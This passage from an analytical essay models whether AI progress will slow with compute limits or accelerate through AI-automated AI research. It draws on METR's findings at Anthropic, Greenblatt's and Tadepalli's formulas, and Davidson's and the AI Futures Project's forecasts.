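Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope on logarithmic axes explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They don't consider the test decisive, because the line flattened slightly at the top and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

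They then applied the model to OpenAI's internal spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years late. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because more of their doublings fall in the slow period. If returns to compute are also falling, as the flattened line may indicate, even a one-week horizon at 50% arrives seven years late instead of two.

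These dates already look too late. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the horizon doubles every seven months, and recent models can reportedly finish week-long tasks. Their result that efficiency slows along with compute is more useful. It assumes that experiments are the only input to research, but adding human researchers barely changes it, since halving the growth rate of compute would still cut the horizon's growth rate by 45%. If AI systems could replace much of the research labour, the model would no longer apply.

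Nobody knows the rate of efficiency gains precisely either. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If compute stopped growing and efficiency gains did not slow, the formula above would give about 4 ECI points a year at the low end and about 10 at the high end. Running models is also getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

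### Will progress slow from 2027?

In February 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that his predictions were "more about appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He argues that recent gains came from kinds of scaling that were cheap at first and are becoming expensive.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of growth in compute becoming harder to sustain. Ord thought developers could increase the compute they use for it about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning. The first tenfold increase raises its total from 11 units to 20, which is less than double. The second raises it from 20 to 110. Similar gains in ability would then require far more compute, and a limit on the total would start to matter.

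Ord also thinks benchmarks can hide the problem. Developers can raise METR's time horizons by letting models use more compute on each task, and the horizon does not include the cost. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 11% of the error. But this error measures how well a model predicts text, and small reductions in it have accompanied large gains in ability.

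*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of GDP, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years because algorithms and hardware would keep improving. This assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate when compute grows more slowly, which Whitfill and colleagues dispute.

Ord expected at most a small slowdown in 2026, and the ECI's steady rise doesn't show one. His forecast for 2027 is untested.

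Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues the opposite, that investment, compute, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It names a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible threats to this growth. Epoch AI repeated in November 2026 that the trends in training "appear set to continue through 2030". This seems to conflict with its warning in May that compute scaling is unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

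The two statements can both be true if the largest training runs take a growing share of total spending, which is growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion run in late 2026 would be followed by a $150 billion run in late 2030, which is about a tenth of what Goldman expects five companies to invest in 2028. The industry could afford that even if its total spending had almost stopped growing, as long as one developer could raise $150 billion to train a single model.

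## Could AI doing AI research make growth keep accelerating?

Growth could keep accelerating if each improvement in AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues trace the idea that it could produce hyperbolic growth to a 1985 discussion by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. AI is probably speeding up research already, at least at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

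### The feedback loop

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast used a standard economic model of research in which compute for experiments was the only input. A more general version is

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β).

Here R is research input of every kind, c is a constant, and A is still the efficiency of AI software. λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6, ten times as much research produces only four times as much progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 24%, unless research input rises.

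While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems did all of it, software that was twice as efficient would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R would rise in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and growth is superexponential. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In all three cases, each doubling time is the previous one divided by 2^(λ−β). The first doubling in the table takes 6 months.

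| λ − β | Change from one doubling to the next | Second doubling | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% less time | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | None | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.3 | 23% more time | 7.4 months | 13.8 months | 39 months | 15 years |

In the top row, growth is hyperbolic, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months.

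We can use past growth rates to estimate which row is closest. If software efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. Suppose efficiency tripled every year while research input doubled. The ratio would be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, and the loop would accelerate. But if half of the measured growth in efficiency came from something other than research, the ratio would be about 0.8, and the loop would slow down.

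Errors of that size are quite possible. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. Much of the measured gain might also come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. A company with a fixed amount of compute couldn't get those gains by adding more AI researchers.

### When experiments run short of compute

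Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and better software doesn't supply it in the same way as it supplies AI researchers. Ryan Greenblatt's model, described by Tadepalli (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes software progress proportional to

L^0.55 × E^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and E is the compute used for research. Suppose this product is the research input R in the feedback loop. If L rises in proportion to A but E stays fixed, R rises only as A^0.55. The loop then accelerates only if 0.55 × λ is larger than β.

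If λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and research needs only labour, the loop would accelerate, with each doubling taking 13% less time than the last. If research also needs E, and E stays fixed, the figure to compare with β is 0.55 × λ, or 0.33. That is less than β, so each doubling would take 5% more time than the last.

Growth in compute can hide this weakness. Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year and E grows 2.5-fold a year. With the same λ and β, the growth rate of efficiency would rise by about 18% in the first year. If E stopped growing, that rate would fall by about 7%. An analyst who saw only the first case might conclude that the loop was self-sustaining, when it depended on a steady supply of new chips.

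AI-assisted research can therefore speed up a company's progress without the acceleration sustaining itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham listed by METR, treats whether progress speeds up and whether the acceleration sustains itself as separate questions.

Compute could also limit progress more than Greenblatt's formula allows. In the formula, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies progress by 12.6, even with no more compute. But if researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, extra labour might achieve almost nothing.

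### What caused Anthropic's speed-up

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, Anthropic without AI assistance would be improving its models only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast as before, depending on whether the contributions are multiplied or added.

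METR was more confident in ruling out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had begun to scale up training compute faster. A larger model can both score higher on benchmarks and write more of a company's code, so faster scaling would raise both even if the extra code did little to speed up research.

Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

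In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

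### How productive would the researchers have to be?

Greenblatt proposes a stricter definition of productivity in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A fourfold gain means the company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. When he wrote the post, he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

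The table uses his formula to convert such gains into software progress. In the middle column, research compute grows no faster than it would have without the productivity gain. In the last column, the company adds extra compute in proportion to the gain.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed-up without extra research compute | Speed-up with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
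| 3.5-fold | 2-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 8-fold | 3.1-fold | 8-fold |
| 12-fold | 3.9-fold | 12-fold |

Without extra compute, researchers need to become 3.5 times as productive to double software progress. A July note by METR (2026) gives the same figure as a guess. It also discusses how much more research someone achieves by writing eight times as much code. If progress depended on the cube root of the amount of code, they would achieve only twice as much. Some of the code may also have no research value, because researchers may write it for the fun of coding with AI.

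These speed-ups are for software alone, but METR measured benchmark scores, which also rise with training compute. In the previous section's example, compute grew fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so software supplied about 41% of the growth in effective compute. If training compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to be 3.2 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers would need to be more than eight times as productive without extra research compute, or 3.2 times as productive with it.

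Those figures depend on how fast software was already improving. In the example it improved threefold a year, but Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of sixfold. At that rate, software would have to improve only 2.7 times as fast as before, and researchers without extra compute would need to be about six times as productive.

An eightfold or even a sixfold gain would be remarkable for tools that still work mainly as assistants. A large increase in research compute would make METR's measured speed-up easier to explain. So would a change that made research itself easier, such as better reinforcement learning methods.

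### Did compute for research grow too?

Karthik Tadepalli argues that it probably did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute to develop a model before the final training run. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, say this compute goes to running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, testing which ideas work, and training models that the company never releases.

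Tadepalli argues that if AI lets researchers produce more ideas, each unit of compute for testing them becomes more valuable, so the company should use more of it. In Greenblatt's formula, the value of one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/E)^0.55. If the price of compute is constant, the company keeps adding compute until L/E returns to its old value, so research compute rises in proportion to the boost from AI.

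On a logarithmic scale, AI labour then accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up and compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives 44% to AI labour and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% comes from other causes. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half, and says this doesn't depend on the exact formula.

However, the size of the increase in compute is inferred, and the price of compute may not be constant. AI chips are scarce, and a company that moves them to research has fewer for training models and serving customers. If the cost of the next unit doubled every time research compute doubled, the company would add much less compute, AI would get about 78% of the credit it shares with the added compute, and AI's share of the total speed-up would be 62%.

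Public spending figures don't resolve this question. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But fourfold growth every year is a constant growth rate, not an acceleration. To double its research compute relative to that trend within a year, Anthropic would have had to increase its total compute eightfold or double the share it used for research. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute. Allocation figures from before and after October 2025 would allow a direct test of Tadepalli's claim.

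METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions about the same events. Suppose software progress doubles in speed and Tadepalli's 44–36–20 split applies. Without AI, the company would have had no reason to buy the extra compute, and progress would be only 1.15 times as fast as before. With AI but without the extra compute, it would be about 1.56 times as fast. AI set off 80% of the speed-up, but 36% of the speed-up also required the extra compute.

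The second comparison matters more for policy, because a government could restrict research compute more easily than it could stop researchers from using AI. Tadepalli thinks his result favours such restrictions. The comparison also matters for forecasts, because a company can double the share of its compute that goes to research only once or twice. After that, research compute can grow only as fast as the company's total.

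### Reaching full automation sooner

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. His reasons are that AI is already better at research than he realised and is improving faster. He considers the report only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after full automation.

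The first conclusion holds even without a self-sustaining loop. If full automation requires another 30 points on a capability index, it is two years away at 15 points a year and about thirteen months away at 28, even if the rate never rises again.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's own data and expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on which curve is used to extrapolate. If Claude's share of the work went from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August and kept rising by the same amount each month, it would reach half in February 2027 and all of it in early 2028. On a logistic curve through the same two points, it would reach half in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve fits better, and the last few tasks may be much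 harder to automate than the first.

Those last tasks could also limit the speed of research as a whole. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and couldn't do any of it while the AI did the rest, research could become at most ten times as fast, however quickly the AI worked.

Full automation would be a large change even without further acceleration. Davidson expects it to make AI progress two to three times as fast. A time horizon that doubles every 4 months grows eightfold a year. At twice that rate, it would double every 2 months and grow 64-fold a year. At three times the rate, it would double every 40 days and grow 512-fold. On a logarithmic axis, the line would bend upwards and then continue straight at a steeper slope.

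### Accelerating afterwards

To judge whether progress would keep accelerating, Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks how strong each one is when compute is fixed. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

**From capability to labour.** Davidson raised his estimate of this stage the most, because a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have produced a large rise in research labour. In the feedback model, labour would then grow more than proportionally to A. If it grew as A^1.5, for example, progress in the earlier case with fixed compute would accelerate instead of slowing, and each doubling would take 6% less time than the last.

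Some of that rise may happen only once. Researchers get a boost from each task they hand over to AI, but the handover ends when AI does everything. After that, any further gains must come from more or better AI systems doing the research. But finishing the handover could also speed up research, because people who check the AI's work may currently be holding it back.

Some economists expect a shortage of compute to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. Davidson thinks Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strongest form of this view, because extra labour doubled the pace of progress even though compute didn't grow any faster. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will hold research back later.

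Tadepalli's post, published sixteen days after Davidson's, challenges the first of those conclusions. If research compute also grew faster, labour did not double the pace by itself, and the speed-up is compatible with a strong bottleneck. Tadepalli's argument doesn't require a strong bottleneck, since Greenblatt's formula gives labour and compute similar weight. But the argument means Davidson's evidence is weaker than it looks until someone knows how Anthropic's research compute changed.

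**From research effort to capability.** Davidson thinks part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research. He takes this as a small sign that research effort produces more progress than he had believed. He also argues that anyone who doubts AI's role in the speed-up must attribute more of it to this stage, because something has to explain the faster progress. Extra research compute could also explain it, even if neither AI researchers nor research itself has become more productive.

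METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in the result. Also, a company that keeps adding chips each year may avoid a shortage for 12 months even if its AI-driven research couldn't keep accelerating with a fixed supply.

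The November evidence therefore makes a self-sustaining loop more likely but doesn't show that one exists. Anthropic's growth rate has risen, but its compute is still growing, AI is still taking over tasks for the first time, and people still direct most of the research. Any of these could produce an acceleration that later stops.

### Forecasts that assume acceleration

Davidson says he is less confident in an accelerating loop than the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, seems to be. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI would be worth more to a company than all its programmers was already mid-2028.

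The group's forecasts have depended on the shape of growth as well as its current rate. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* included a case in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The model added the effect of AI doing research separately, so the time horizon could accelerate before AI had automated any research.

A small change in the shape of the curve can move the forecast by years. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and the next doubling took 4 months. A horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding, is about 14 doublings away. If every doubling takes 4 months, the horizon reaches 125 years around December 2030. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it gets there around November 2028.

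METR's result has changed some forecasts. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. thezvi estimates that the speed-up is several months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, although measured capabilities had been behind that scenario. He adds that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away.

That extrapolation assumes the growth rate will keep rising, which a single doubling can't establish. If Anthropic's old rate was 15 points a year, its current rate is about 28. Over the next year, a constant rate would add about 28 points, while a rate that doubled again during the year would add about 41. METR's confidence interval for the current rate runs from about 22 to 42 points a year, so either gain could occur without further acceleration. To tell whether the rate is still rising, analysts would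 need a more precise estimate of the current rate or several more years of data, along with a record of how much compute Anthropic used for research.
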